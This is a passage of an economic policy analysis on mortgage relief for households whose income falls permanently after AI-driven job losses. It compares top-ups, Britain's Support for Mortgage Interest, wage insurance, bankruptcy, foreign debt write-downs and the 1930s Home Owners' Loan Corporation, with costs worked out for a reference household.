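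Even so, grants like these don't have to work very often to pay for themselves. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have recently lost an average of $72,000 on each bad loan they had to close out, so $15,000 grants recover their cost if they prevent such a loss for about one recipient in five. Reaching that rate depends on giving the grants to borrowers who would otherwise default, since most borrowers in trouble keep paying anyway.

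### Britain's loan

Britain has paid mortgage interest for benefit claimants for decades, under what it now calls Support for Mortgage Interest. In 1995 it covered 499,000 claimants at an average of about £2,000 a year, or roughly £1 billion in all, according to UK Housing Review's *Mortgage interest taken into account for income support*. Falling interest rates and unemployment had reduced the number of claimants to 111,000 by 2017. In April 2018 the government turned the benefit into an interest-bearing loan.

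The number of recipients then fell sharply, and was about 12,000 households in early 2023 and 14,500 in November 2025 (Laleye, *Families on benefits rush to little-known DWP scheme to cover mortgage costs*, 2026). The state takes a legal charge on the home as security, although people who move can take the loan with them, according to the official guidance *Mortgages*. Apparently many claimants preferred to find the money elsewhere or didn't want to go further into debt. The drop greatly reduced the cost to taxpayers, but the figures don't show how many of those who stayed away went without food or fell behind on their payments instead.

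Unlike either American fund, the scheme has no time limit. Which?'s *Mortgage support* explains that an owner who still qualifies can stay on it indefinitely. But it pays little, covering interest on no more than £200,000 of a working-age claimant's loan, a limit the government last raised in January 2009. Turn2us' *Support for Mortgage Interest Loan* gives the rate as 3.66%, so the scheme pays at most £610 a month. If the reference household's loan were in pounds, its interest would be £2,000 a month. The household would also have to qualify for a means-tested benefit first, and on £45,000 a year it probably wouldn't.

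Waiting times were another problem. Until April 2023, claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, had to wait nine months for help, far longer than most borrowers' savings last. The government then cut the wait to three months.

A loan with no time limit is in effect a payment pause with the state as the lender, so it has the same weakness when incomes don't return. Suppose the American government lent the reference household its $1,236 a month at 6% instead of giving it. The household has about $70,000 of equity after selling costs and gains a little more each year as it pays off the mortgage. If house prices held steady, the new debt would use up all of that equity in about six years. The family would have paid for those years in the house with its own equity, and the taxpayer would have lost almost nothing. After that, or sooner if prices fell, the loan would in effect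 become a grant.

### Insuring the wage

Wage insurance pays workers part of the gap between their old wage and a lower wage in a new job, so it fits the reference household's situation, whereas unemployment insurance pays people who have no job. The United States has run a small wage insurance scheme under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Workers aged 50 or over who took a new job paying less than $50,000 could receive half the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000.

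The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive used Census Bureau records to compare workers on either side of the age limit. Those who qualified earned more in total over the following years, mainly because they returned to work sooner, and the programme paid for itself. A randomised trial in Canada in the 1990s, the Earnings Supplement Project, was less encouraging. It offered displaced workers three-quarters of their wage loss for up to two years if they found full-time work within six months, but it raised the share who did so by only about four percentage points.

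Neither study measured defaults, so the results provide little evidence about mortgages. The payments are also small compared with the losses in an AI shock. The American maximum is $417 a month, a third of what the reference household needs. Replacing half of the household's $135,000 loss would cost $67,500 a year, more than four times the $14,800 that would make its mortgage affordable. A mortgage top-up is therefore the cheaper way to keep this family in its house. Wage insurance would leave the family more money for other expenses and reward the earner for taking the new job.

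The evidence that wage insurance gets people back to work faster may also not carry over to rapid automation. Wage insurance works partly by encouraging people to stop waiting for a job like their old one. If the old job has disappeared, they are right to stop waiting, but the lower wage continues after the payments end at two years. And if thousands of former programmers compete for the same openings, a subsidy for accepting lower pay could let employers offer less.

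### Proposals for workers displaced by AI

Several American proposals from 2025 would give money or services to workers who lose jobs to AI. Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund, financed by AI companies, whose purposes would include retraining. Senator Bernie Sanders backed a "robot tax" on large companies to help the workers they displace. The AI company Anthropic published a list of economists' ideas that included a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance for AI, but it did not endorse every idea. In Britain, the investment minister Jason Stockwood suggested in early 2026 that some form of basic income might be needed for people in industries that AI wipes out, although this was not government policy.

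The most prominent opponent was David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who in 2025 dismissed the idea of people living on government payments instead of working as a fantasy of the left. Such objections concern permanent support for people who don't work, so they have less force against wage insurance, which pays only those who have found a job.

Any scheme reserved for victims of AI would need proof that AI caused their layoffs. Under the trade programme, the Labor Department had to certify that foreign competition had caused a group's layoffs. Proving that AI did so would be harder, because a company can cut staff after a bad year and never rehire. A bookkeeper also owes the same mortgage payment whether she loses her job to software or to her employer's bankruptcy. Paying people according to how far their income has fallen avoids the need to prove the cause, but it covers more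 people and so costs more.

### How long the payments stay cheaper

At a 6% discount rate, topping up the reference household's payment costs $28,000 in present value for two years, $64,000 for five, $111,000 for ten and $206,000 for the loan's full 30 years. The alternative is a one-off subsidy large enough to persuade the lender to accept $1,162 a month for 40 years.

| Fall in house price | One-off subsidy for a lasting modification | Top-ups cost more if they last longer than |
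|---|---|---|
| 20% | $89,000 | 7½ years |
| 30% | $51,000 | Just under 4 years |
| 40% | $14,000 | About 1 year |

Top-ups cost more in the long run because they repay the lender in full, while a modification gives the lender only what it would have got from foreclosure. In the first row, the lender ends up with $300,000 after a modification and $400,000 after 30 years of top-ups, and taxpayers fund the difference.

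The government can stop top-ups, an advantage the table leaves out. If the salary returns after a year, the government has spent about $14,400 and the lender has lost nothing, whereas the $89,000 is gone as soon as the government pays it. It therefore makes sense to start with top-ups and switch to a modification once the income is clearly not coming back, or sooner in a city where house prices are falling quickly. The government should also say in advance that the top-ups will end, because lenders have little reason to accept a loss while they are being paid in full.

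Work incentives depend mostly on how the top-up shrinks as pay rises. If it always fills the gap above 31% of income, the household loses 31 cents of help for every extra dollar it earns, until its income reaches about $93,000 and the help stops. Income tax comes on top of that. This noticeably discourages work, but less than losing all unemployment benefits on taking a job. In *Assessing the Stabilizing Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions*, Gorn and Trigari (2024) found that extra spending by the unemployed outweighed the harm to the labour market, and that the extensions lowered unemployment by at most 0.36 percentage points in the Great Recession. Their model assumes that the recession ends, and an extension that keeps people waiting for a vanished occupation would probably do worse.

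Aid prevents the most defaults among people with almost no savings, so a government could save a lot by excluding households that still have money in the bank. Professionals often have more than $500, at least for the first few months. But checking savings takes staff and paperwork, which delays aid, and the Hardest Hit Fund's six-month wait was longer than many households could last. A workable compromise is to pay quickly on proof of a lost wage, then check savings later and recover the money from those who didn't need it. The pandemic fund also excluded loans above $726,200 in most of the country in 2023. A similar limit would exclude some of the professionals in expensive cities whose defaults would hurt banks most.

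Renters are the hardest group to justify leaving out. A neighbour who pays $2,398 in rent and loses the same salary would get nothing from a mortgage fund. The owner would get $14,800 a year and, after five years, would have paid off nearly $28,000 of the loan, partly with public money. General income support would help both households. Berger, Collins and colleagues found that more generous state tax credits and unemployment insurance reduced evictions as well as foreclosures.

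There is a case for treating owners differently, because a foreclosure costs neighbours and lenders money as well as the family, and much of the loss on American home loans falls on companies that the federal government controls. Those reasons justify preventing the foreclosure, but not adding to the owner's wealth. Britain's rule of paying only interest mostly avoids that problem. If the lender agreed to wait for the principal, the reference household would need $838 a month (about $10,000 a year) instead of $1,236.

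## How can households be released from debts they will never repay?

Courts can release households from debt one at a time, after checking what each owns and earns, or a parliament can cut every loan of a certain kind at once. Courts target relief better but work slowly. General write-downs reach far more people, most of whom would have kept paying anyway. Neither route restores a lost salary. On $45,000 a year, the reference household could not afford its house even after the most generous write-downs described below. Release helps it most if it is willing to sell the house or stay on as a tenant.

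### How American bankruptcy treats a mortgage

A discharge is a court order that ends a borrower's duty to pay. About four in five Americans who file for bankruptcy use Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code. They hand over any property the law does not protect, and the court cancels unsecured debts such as card balances and medical bills. Most filers have little to hand over, so creditors recover about 1% of what they are owed, according to research cited in *Debt Relief and Debtor Outcomes* (Dobbie and Song, 2014). Because the house backs a mortgage, Chapter 7 cancels that debt only if the borrower gives up the house.

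Chapter 7 would still help the reference household after a bad sale, because it would cancel the $71,000 that a lender with recourse could claim if the house sold for $350,000. Without bankruptcy, the lender could get a court order for up to a quarter of the earner's take-home pay. But since 2005, the income test for Chapter 7 has been based on income over the previous six months, so someone who has just lost a $180,000 salary can appear to earn too much to qualify.

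Under Chapter 13, borrowers keep their property and repay part of their debts over three to five years, after which the court cancels most of the remaining unsecured debts. Borrowers can spread mortgage arrears over the plan, but they must also resume normal mortgage payments. If the reference household were two years behind, a five-year plan would raise its payment to $3,358 a month, which is 22% of its old income and 90% of its new one. Chapter 13 can therefore save the home of a family whose salary has returned, but in the permanent shock the plan would fail almost immediately.

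### What a discharge did for borrowers

People who get bankruptcy protection were usually in better shape beforehand than people whose cases the courts dismiss, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Dobbie and Song (2015) instead used the random assignment of cases to judges in most American bankruptcy courts. Some judges approve more Chapter 13 plans than others, so similar borrowers can get different decisions by chance. The study linked about 500,000 filings from 1992 to 2005 to tax, death and foreclosure records.

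The method divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in approvals. Borrowers whose judge was one standard deviation more lenient were about 2.25 percentage points more likely to get protection, and they earned about $129 a year more. If the extra approvals explain the whole gap, protection raised the earnings of the people it reached by roughly $129 ÷ 0.0225, or $5,700 a year. With controls for age, past earnings and other traits, the estimate is $5,562 a year over five years, a rise of 25%. Protection also lowered the five-year foreclosure rate by 19.1 percentage points and the five-year death rate by 1.2 percentage points.

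Most of the earnings gain from protection came from avoiding further decline. Filers who got protection earned about as much afterwards as before, while those whose cases were dismissed were earning around $4,000 less five years after filing than their earlier earnings path implied. Creditors seizing wages probably explains some of that gap, since protection raised earnings by $5,635 in states that allow this and by $3,193 in the four states that ban it. Protection also made people 24.6 percentage points more likely to stay in the same job, perhaps because they no longer had to move house or change employer to escape creditors.

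The 19.1-point fall in foreclosures can't describe the average filer, because only 14.9% of all dismissed filers went through foreclosure. It applies to borderline cases, who may have been at much higher risk, and the true effect could be smaller. The estimated effect on death rates ranges from almost nothing to implausibly large. The filers earned only about $22,000 a year before bankruptcy. Those with above-median earnings gained $8,650 a year, against $1,691 for the rest, which is mildly encouraging for laid-off professionals, though hardly any filers resembled the reference household.

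The evidence on Chapter 7 is weaker because judges approve nearly all cases. A less reliable comparison of filers before and after their cases estimated that earnings rose by $1,639 to $1,936 a year and the foreclosure rate fell by 1.7 percentage points. The study does not test whether easy bankruptcy encourages reckless borrowing, since everyone in it had already borrowed and filed.

### The power Congress refused to give judges

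American bankruptcy judges can reduce the debt on a holiday home or a yacht to what the property is worth. The rest becomes unsecured debt, which the court can discharge. The law does not allow this reduction, called a cram-down, for the mortgage on a main home, though some courts did until the Supreme Court stopped them in June 1993. *Effect of Principal Reduction on Household Distress* applies the same judge-assignment method to those courts and reports that a discharge cut the five-year foreclosure rate by 29 percentage points. A 2023 version of the study also compares people who filed before and after the ruling.

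HAMP's write-downs barely reduced defaults, but they left borrowers owing more than their homes were worth. A cram-down cancels all of that excess and comes with relief from card debts as well, which may explain why its results differ from HAMP's.

In 2009 Senator Dick Durbin, backed by President Obama, proposed extending cram-downs to main homes. Inman's *Senate nixes mortgage cram-downs* (2009) reports that the amendment covered only owners who were already in foreclosure and whose lenders had not offered them help. The House had approved a version of the plan, but the Senate rejected the amendment by 51 votes to 45, with a dozen Democrats voting against it. The House voted down another attempt that December, according to PolitiFact.

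Lenders opposed to Durbin's amendment said that if judges could cut mortgages, banks would charge everyone more to cover the risk (The Christian Science Monitor, *Among Democrats, a rift over siding with banks*, 2009). That is plausible, since the 1930s foreclosure moratoria raised farm borrowing costs by about a tenth, although the amendment was much narrower. Senator John Thune objected that it would reward bad behaviour by lenders and borrowers in other states (Office of Senator John Thune, *Senate Rejects Bankruptcy 'Cramdown' Provision*, 2009). His objection is weaker for an AI shock, because the borrowers took out loans they could afford.

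Lobbying also mattered. Mortgage bankers' lobbyists gave senators more than $1.8 million in campaign contributions in 2008, according to The Washington Times (2009). American Banker's *Senate Rejects Cram-Down, House OKs Credit Card Reform* reports that the administration did little to win votes, possibly because it feared a sudden glut of bankruptcy filings.

### Ireland's court-imposed plans

Ireland went further with its Personal Insolvency Act of 2012, which created three procedures. The first let people with almost no income or assets have small unsecured debts cancelled after three years of supervision. The second settled larger unsecured debts, normally over five years. The third, the Personal Insolvency Arrangement, ran for six or seven years and also covered up to €3 million of secured debt, including mortgages.

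At first, lenders in Ireland could block an arrangement. After a 2015 reform, a court could impose one over a lender's objection if it left the lender no worse off than selling the home would. *The Right Tool for the Job?*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Bergthaler, Garrido and Rosha (2023), describes how banks responded with delay and appeals. In 2017, courts decided 203 contested cases and imposed only 65 arrangements. Including those that lenders agreed to, there were 1,115 arrangements that year.

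The Irish rule would do little for the reference household if house prices fell only moderately. After a 20% fall, the family would still have to pay $1,651 a month, or 44% of its income, to match what the lender would get from foreclosure. A court can impose a plan over a bank's objection only if the family can afford the payments.

Some European schemes let the lender reclaim part of the cancelled debt if the home later sells for more than the plan assumed. This feature would suit a shock of unknown length.

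### Writing down everyone's loans

Iceland and Hungary reduced what households owed by applying general rules. Icelanders had borrowed heavily through loans linked to consumer prices or foreign currencies, so when the króna collapsed in 2008, their debts rose sharply and their wages did not keep up.

The first general measure was the 110% option, under which lenders cut mortgages to 110% of the home's value. Hauksson (2015), in slides from Iceland's central bank, puts the resulting write-offs at 3% of GDP. The courts found currency-linked loans illegal, which cut the principal on those loans by more than half and wiped out debts worth 11% of GDP.

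A second scheme followed in 2014. It cancelled the part of the 2007–2010 price indexation that exceeded 4.8%, which amounted to a cut of about 13%, up to 4 million krónur per household (Government of Iceland's *Government Action Plan for Household Debt Relief* (2013)). The government subtracted any earlier relief. Bergthaler and colleagues put the cost at nearly 4.25% of GDP and say it reached almost 80% of households. A tax on financial institutions paid for the scheme, and most of the burden fell on foreign creditors of Iceland's failed banks. Few governments will have a similar group to charge. The relief took effect only in 2015, when the average household had mostly recovered, according to *Mortgage Debt and Household Expenditure*.

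In Hungary, more than half of household lending was in foreign currency, and over a fifth of those loans were in trouble. The government first made banks refund charges it judged unfair, such as those from unilateral interest rate increases. Moody's estimated the refunds at about €1 billion, or 11% of the banking system's capital (RANE's *Hungary to Address Foreign-Denominated Loan Repayments* (2014)). The government then converted the mortgages into forints. Hungary's central bank, in its May 2015 *Financial Stability Report*, counted 500,000 converted contracts. It had supplied banks with €9 billion of foreign currency so that the conversion would not leave them exposed to exchange-rate changes.

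The conversion used the market exchange rate of November 2014, according to the Croatian Banking Association, so by itself it cancelled no debt. Average debt payments fell by 20% to 25% because of the refunds and lower interest rates. The conversion also protected borrowers from the Swiss franc's sharp rise in January 2015. Earlier Hungarian schemes were harsher on lenders, converting loans at old exchange rates and making banks forgive a quarter of the principal. They moved more than 1.5% of GDP to households, with banks bearing two-thirds of the cost and the state the rest.

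These schemes gave borrowers little reason to stop paying, because eligibility depended on the kind of loan they already had, and a family that missed payments in 2014 got no more than one that didn't. But the schemes were wasteful. A 13% cut to every American mortgage would cost about $1.7 trillion, more than the $1.34 trillion total owed by the people in the permanent shock.

### Who stops paying

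Greece ran into moral hazard, where protection from the consequences of default encourages people to default. Its 2010 Katseli law let over-indebted households ask a court to cancel most of their debts while they kept their home. The law also banned foreclosure on main homes with a tax value below €300,000, which covered 98.7% of the homes in one large bank's records. The ban was in a separate article, so it also protected people who never applied for relief and never had to show that they were poor.

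Artavanis and Spyridopoulos (2019), in *Collateral Enforcement and Strategic Behavior*, used this mistake to identify borrowers who could pay but chose not to. Someone who couldn't pay had a strong reason to apply, since applying cost €50 and could cancel up to 80% or 90% of the debt. Someone who could pay would avoid exposing their finances in an application and rely on the ban instead. The researchers therefore classed delinquent borrowers as strategic if they had not applied, had withdrawn their application, or had lost in court.

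By this measure, 37% of delinquent borrowers could have paid. They made up 16% of all mortgage borrowers in the sample, which implies that about 43% of borrowers were delinquent and 27% couldn't pay. Of the 73% who could pay, about 22% had stopped on purpose, and the rest kept paying even though the bank couldn't take their home. The method may count some confused or frightened people as strategic defaulters, but the law had heavy press coverage and applying was cheap, which makes this less likely.

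The borrowers who exploited the rules by deliberately stopping payment are a concern because an AI shock would affect many people like them, who understand contracts and have lost income but still have some money. Lawyers were 23% more likely than people in similar professions to stop paying deliberately, and finance workers were 14% more likely. Well-off pensioners whose pensions had fallen by about 30% were also more likely to do so than poorer pensioners who had lost almost nothing.

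Greek courts could not cope with the caseload. Only about 5,000 people had their debts reorganised between 2011 and 2016, out of more than 100,000 petitions, and courts set some hearings eight years ahead. Excessive forbearance contributed to Greek banks needing new capital three times. About 195,000 borrowers with €6.1 billion of loans were still in the scheme at the end of 2024, according to Proto Thema's *Decline in mortgage lending, fears of foreclosures and investment uncertainty* (2026). Early in 2026 Greece's supreme court ruled that borrowers under the law owe interest on each instalment, instead of on the whole remaining debt. Proto Thema reports that this could leave a gap of up to €1 billion in state-guaranteed loan securities. The government then chose to apply the ruling to every active plan, affecting more than 100,000 people (Parapolitika's *Greece slashes debt repayments*).

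India's 2008 farm debt waiver shows a slower version of the problem. The government cancelled overdue bank loans for small farmers and offered those with more land a discount if they paid the rest. Farmers who had kept up their payments got nothing. According to Artavanis and Spyridopoulos, Giné and Kanz (2017) found that the waiver significantly affected strategic default, which then varied with the state election cycle. Presumably farmers had learned to delay repayment until politicians promised another waiver.

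Attaching conditions to debt relief seems to reduce strategic default. Artavanis told S&P Global that strategic default was lower under Greece's later relief schemes, and he credited their specific eligibility rules and strict demands on borrowers' future behaviour. A government could reduce it further by setting a past cut-off date for eligibility and by checking borrowers' income instead of their arrears.

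### What these write-downs would do for the reference household

Suppose the house is now worth $350,000 and the salary is not coming back. The table applies each country's terms to the $400,000 loan, leaving out Iceland's cap and assuming that the Greek court values the house at its market price.

| Measure | Debt left | Monthly payment | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | $2,398 | 64% |
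| Iceland's 110% option | $385,000 | $2,308 | 62% |
| Cram-down to the home's value | $350,000 | $2,098 | 56% |
| Iceland's 13% cut | $348,000 | $2,086 | 56% |
| Hungary's 20–25% lower payments | Not fixed | $1,800–$1,920 | 48–51% |
| Greek court plan: 80% of the home's value over 35 years | $280,000 | $1,597 | 43% |

None of these measures lowers the payment to HAMP's 31% target. To reach it at 6% over 30 years, the debt would have to fall to about $194,000, and a cram-down would reduce it that far only if the house had lost 61% of its value. The measures dealt with debts that had grown too large for steady incomes, whereas the reference household has an ordinary debt and a much smaller income than before.

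### Staying on as a tenant

Ireland also lets some families give up ownership without moving. Under its mortgage-to-rent scheme, the owner surrenders the home, a housing body or investor buys it from the lender, and the family stays as a social tenant with a rent linked to its income. The scheme has been small, taking from 2012 until some time in the 2020s to complete 2,000 cases, which helped 5,910 people (Government of Ireland's *Almost 6,000 people remaining in their homes*). Each case requires a willing lender, a willing buyer and a household that qualifies for social housing.

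Suppose a public landlord buys the reference household's home for $400,000 with money borrowed at 6%. Interest costs $24,000 a year, and property tax and upkeep, at 2.5% of the price, add $10,000. If the family pays 31% of its income in rent, or $13,950, taxpayers cover the other $20,000 or so. Subsidizing the mortgage to make it affordable would cost less, at $14,800 a year, but the family would still have to pay the $10,000 for tax and upkeep, so housing would take 53% of its income. The public landlord could also sell the house later. The cost is still high for one family, and a cheaper rented home would need far less public money.

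### Could the courts handle millions of cases?

American courts are better able than most to handle a wave of filings, having received 1.5 million consumer bankruptcy filings in 2010. Households in the permanent shock hold $1.34 trillion of mortgages. That is about 3.4 million households if each owes as much as the reference household, and more if their loans are smaller. The courts could probably manage if a fifth of these households filed over a year or two, but if all of them filed in one year, their filings alone would be more than twice the 2010 total.

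The load on courts depends more on the kind of case than on the number of cases. A Chapter 7 filer never meets the judge unless someone objects, whereas every Chapter 13 plan needs a hearing, and fewer than half end in a discharge. Of the 205 court offices in Dobbie and Song's records, 110 had only one Chapter 13 judge. Cram-downs would add a dispute over each house's value, which Bergthaler and colleagues describe as extremely hard to settle while prices are falling. They still think judicial modification could have worked in the United States after 2008, because the country had experienced courts with spare capacity. European countries relied on new systems and inexperienced judges, and Bergthaler and colleagues conclude that relying on insolvency law to resolve a mortgage crisis was "possibly misplaced".

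### Why release may suit a permanent loss better

When income is gone for good, the strongest argument for release over modification is that it leaves almost everyone involved better off. With the house worth $350,000, a lasting modification would need a $51,000 taxpayer subsidy. A sale with the lender's agreement would cost taxpayers nothing. Even after cancelling the rest of the debt, the lender would receive $329,000, compared with $262,500 from foreclosure. The family would lose the house but could move to a cheaper home, or to a city with better jobs, without the remaining debt.

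Mortgage modification ties a family to one house and one debt for most of its working life. Greek courts made some home-saving plans so long that officials discussed letting borrowers' heirs inherit them. Bergthaler and colleagues see a conflict between giving borrowers a fresh start and letting them keep their homes. They add that bad mortgages fell much more slowly in Cyprus, Greece and Ireland, where courts could impose new terms, than in Portugal and Spain, which combined foreclosures with informal deals. The comparison is rough because the crises differed, but it suggests that plans built around saving the house can delay relief for years.

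Release also has drawbacks that do not show up in a calculation for one household. If thousands of families in the same city sell at once, prices fall further, and the next family gets less than $350,000. Discharge also does not protect anyone against a second loss of income. Some European countries bar people from using insolvency again for at least ten years. A couple there could clear their debts after one layoff, fall back into debt after another during that period, and be unable to discharge the new debts.

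## What happened when the United States bought a million home loans in the 1930s?

In 1933, while many states were delaying foreclosures, the federal government began buying mortgages. By 1936, a temporary public agency called the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) had bought 1,017,821 troubled mortgages, about a fifth of all mortgages on owner-occupied nonfarm homes. It gave each borrower a new loan on easier terms and later foreclosed on 19.4% of these loans. Taxpayers lost a little under 2% of the money lent, though they risked far more. Much of the help came from longer repayment periods, which most American borrowers already have today, and from jobs that eventually came back.

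### From application to new loan

The HOLC helped only owners who lived in their homes. It excluded farms, buildings with more than four units and homes it valued above $20,000. Fishback, Rose and Snowden (2013) estimate in *An HOLC Primer*, a chapter of their history of the agency, that the value limit ruled out 3% to 4% of owned homes nationally but 10% to 11% in New York City. Borrowers also had to be in distress on June 13, 1933, the day the agency's founding law took effect. Congress later admitted people who defaulted after that date, but only if unemployment or another misfortune beyond their control caused the default. An owner who could still pay therefore had little to gain from skipping payments.

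The Home Loan Bank Board's *Final Report to the Congress of the United States* (1952) describes how the HOLC handled an application. A local office interviewed the applicant, asked the lender about the state of the loan and ordered a character report from a credit agency. A staff appraiser valued the house, and if the case still looked sound, an independent appraiser valued it again. If the house needed repairs, contractors bid for the work. A state committee then fixed the official value, and the HOLC negotiated a price with the lender. At the closing, an attorney paid the lender, usually in HOLC bonds, cleared the owner's back taxes and had the owner sign a new mortgage.

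Each new loan equalled the total the HOLC had paid out, and the law capped it at 80% of the home's appraised value. Joshua Clark of Idaho had borrowed $1,250 in 1929 towards a $3,000 house. By early 1935 he owed $1,149 of principal, $342 for 40 months of missed interest and $416 for taxes and insurance. The HOLC added $310 for a new roof and paint and $55 in closing costs. This made a loan of $2,272, just under 80% of the repaired house's appraised value of $2,850. Clark's lender was repaid in full.

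Clark owed no less than before, so his relief came from the terms of his new loan. The standard HOLC loan charged 5% and ran for 15 years with equal monthly payments, and many borrowers could pay only interest until June 1936. Private lenders charged 6% to 8%, often on short loans, which had ruined owners who could not refinance. Building and loan associations, co-operative lenders that financed many homes, offered longer loans, which borrowers repaid by buying shares in the association. The economist George Selgin explains for the Cato Institute that a member who defaulted lost these savings as well as the house. *The Borrowers' Good Deal*, another chapter by Fishback and colleagues, compares what each loan would have cost Clark, who earned about $100 a month in 1933.

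| Loan of $2,272 | Monthly payment |
|---|---|
| Private five-year loan at 8%, principal due at the end | $15.15 |
| Building and loan association, 8%, 11 to 13 years | $26.65 |
| HOLC, 15 years at 5% | $17.97 |
| HOLC, interest only until June 1936 | $9.47, then $19.31 |
| HOLC after the 1939 easing, 25 years at 4.5% | $10.95 |

The HOLC mattered most as a lender of last resort. Just over half the borrowers in a sample from New York, New Jersey and Connecticut owed less than 80% of what their homes would have sold for. They should have been able to sell and clear their debts, but buyers couldn't get mortgages.

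### Persuading the lenders

The government could not force lenders to sell their loans, and at first many did not want the bonds it offered as payment. The Treasury guaranteed the 4% interest but not the principal, so the bonds traded for as little as 80 to 85 cents on the dollar. A lender who refused them could get cash, but only for a debt of up to 40% of the home's value. In January 1934 President Roosevelt proposed guaranteeing the principal too, and their price jumped. The bonds reached face value in April, when Congress passed the guarantee. The HOLC could then issue new bonds at 3%, and taxpayers took over the risk that borrowers would not repay.

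The 80% limit was the other obstacle, because house prices had fallen by 20% to 50% in most of the country. The HOLC got around it by appraising many homes at what it considered their normal, long-run value. *The Lenders' Good Deal*, by the same three historians, gives the example of a house bought for $2,000 in 1929 that would sell for $1,200 in 1934, and whose owner owes $1,200. At the market price, the HOLC could lend at most $960, so the lender would have to give up $240. If the HOLC valued the house at $1,500, it could lend $1,200 and pay the lender in full. Appraisers in the Camden, New Jersey, office had instructions to "make the appraisal high enough to cover it", according to a 1934 memo.

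Harriss (1951) points out in *Appraisal Policies* that Congress paid little attention to appraisals when it wrote the law, although the programme's success depended on them. In the three-state sample, the HOLC's appraisals exceeded its own estimates of market prices by a modest 4.2% on average, partly because borrowers with small debts didn't need a generous valuation. The markup was 6.3% on homes that the HOLC later foreclosed on.

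Selgin argues that lenders gained most from the programme, and the sample strongly supports this view. On average, first-mortgage holders recovered over 96% of what they were owed, including interest that many would not otherwise have collected. Second-mortgage holders, whose claims ranked lower, recovered about 45%. The HOLC estimated that lenders forgave only 7% of borrowers' debts across all its loans.

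Fishback and colleagues argue that the HOLC could reach a million borrowers only by offering prices that lenders would accept. Hope for Homeowners, a program Congress created in 2008, supports their argument. Lenders who cut a debt to 96.5% of the home's current value would receive federal insurance on the new loan. The government designed the program for about 400,000 borrowers, but it reached fewer than 600, according to the conclusion to Fishback, Rose and Snowden's *Well Worth Saving* (2013).

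But this doesn't show that the HOLC had to pay so much. The lenders it bought from had usually gone more than two years without payment, and foreclosure meant selling into a collapsed market. Fishback and colleagues found no sign that the agency bargained with lenders over several loans at once, which might have won it a discount. The HOLC's spending also helped others besides solvent lenders. About 13% of its loans came from failed institutions, where the money went to depositors and creditors, and $230 million of the $3.1 billion it spent went to back taxes, which helped local governments that were short of revenue.

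### A staff of 20,000 and a second round of arrears

The HOLC employed 20,811 people in 458 offices by November 1934, 17 months after it opened, and had a lawyer and an appraiser in each of the country's roughly 3,000 counties. Applicants still faced a six-month backlog. In its first year, the agency received 80% of its eventual applications but made only 38% of its loans. Of 1,885,356 applications, 54% ended in a loan. An internal study of 577,642 failed applications attributed 18% to homes worth too little to support an offer the lender would accept, 16% to applicants who withdrew and 13% to people who weren't in enough distress.

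The HOLC could recruit quickly because many lawyers, clerks and appraisers were unemployed. A government could not hire so quickly in a normal labour market, but an automation shock would put many of the same professions out of work.

Many borrowers still struggled to pay after refinancing. The interest-only period ended in June 1936, when many had no steady job, and by July nearly 40% of borrowers were more than three months behind. Unemployment was 14% in 1937 and 19% in 1938. The HOLC tried to avoid foreclosing. Its field staff helped people find jobs, claim public relief or rent out rooms, and in 64% of the foreclosures up to 1941 it had waited more than a year after payments stopped. It was much harder on people who could pay. It pursued one borrower in Memphis for the rest of his debt after discovering that he planned to hand over his house and buy the one next door.

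The HOLC eventually took over 198,141 homes. It repaired them, rented many out and spread the sales over several years to avoid pushing prices down further.

In 1939 Congress let the Home Owners' Loan Corporation stretch loans to as long as 25 years, and the agency cut the interest rate on all its loans to 4.5%. It extended 249,904 loans, about half of which were at least a year in arrears. By June 1941, according to the Home Loan Bank Board, 96.5% of accounts were in satisfactory condition. Part of that improvement was bookkeeping, because an extension added the arrears to the principal. A borrower who was a year behind became up to date without paying anything (Harriss, *Financial Liquidation of the Home Owners' Loan Corporation*, 1951). Still, the longer loans and lower rate made payments much easier to keep up, and serious arrears never returned to their earlier level.

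### Did it hold up house prices?

The HOLC lent most where housing was in the worst shape, so a simple comparison would make its loans look harmful. To get around this, two research teams used owners' distance from HOLC offices. Owners who lived farther away were less likely to apply for and get a loan, however distressed they were. The method works only if distance affected housing only through lending, which is a strong assumption because the HOLC put most of its offices in larger places.

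*The Influence of the Home Owners' Loan Corporation on Housing Markets* (Fishback, Flores-Lagunes and colleagues, 2011) and *Repairing a Mortgage Crisis* (Courtemanche and Snowden, 2011) both found that HOLC lending raised home values and ownership in small counties. *Repairing Mortgage and Housing Markets*, a chapter by Fishback, Rose and Snowden, applies the estimates to a typical county with fewer than 50,000 people. The median home there was worth $2,278 in 1930. By 1940 its value had fallen to $1,431, and without the HOLC it would have fallen to $1,200. The programme therefore prevented about a fifth of the decline over the decade, and two-thirds of the decline that would have happened after 1934.

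The estimates also imply 155 more homeowners in a county that had 1,200 in 1930. This looks too high. In the average county, 14% of owners applied and the HOLC approved 48% of those, which would mean only about 80 loans. Each loan would have had to account for nearly two of the extra homeowners. Some spillover is plausible, since fewer foreclosures would have supported neighbours' house prices, but the effect on ownership was probably smaller than estimated.

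Neither team found a clear effect in counties with more than 50,000 people. The distance method may work badly in cities, or city lenders may have coped better without help. The evidence for this kind of programme is therefore weakest in the large cities that would be most exposed to an AI shock. Courtemanche and Snowden also found no increase in home building.

### The profit that wasn't

In April 1946 the HOLC's chairman, John Fahey, predicted that it would close with an $11 million profit, and people who wanted a new HOLC after 2007 often repeated the claim. The agency's accounts show a $14 million surplus, but they leave out about $92 million that the Treasury paid, mainly in interest on the money it borrowed to give the HOLC its starting capital. Subtracting that turns the surplus into a loss of $78 million, of which $25 million came from the HOLC's investments in savings institutions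 and $53 million from buying and refinancing mortgages. Fishback and colleagues use a government audit to break down the $53 million in *The Cost to Taxpayers and Subsidies to the Housing Market*.

| Mortgage programme, 1933–1951 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Interest and other income | 1,230 |
| Interest on HOLC bonds | −598 |
| Interest paid by the Treasury | −83 |
| Running costs | −264 |
| Losses, nearly all on foreclosed homes | −338 |
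| Result | −53 |

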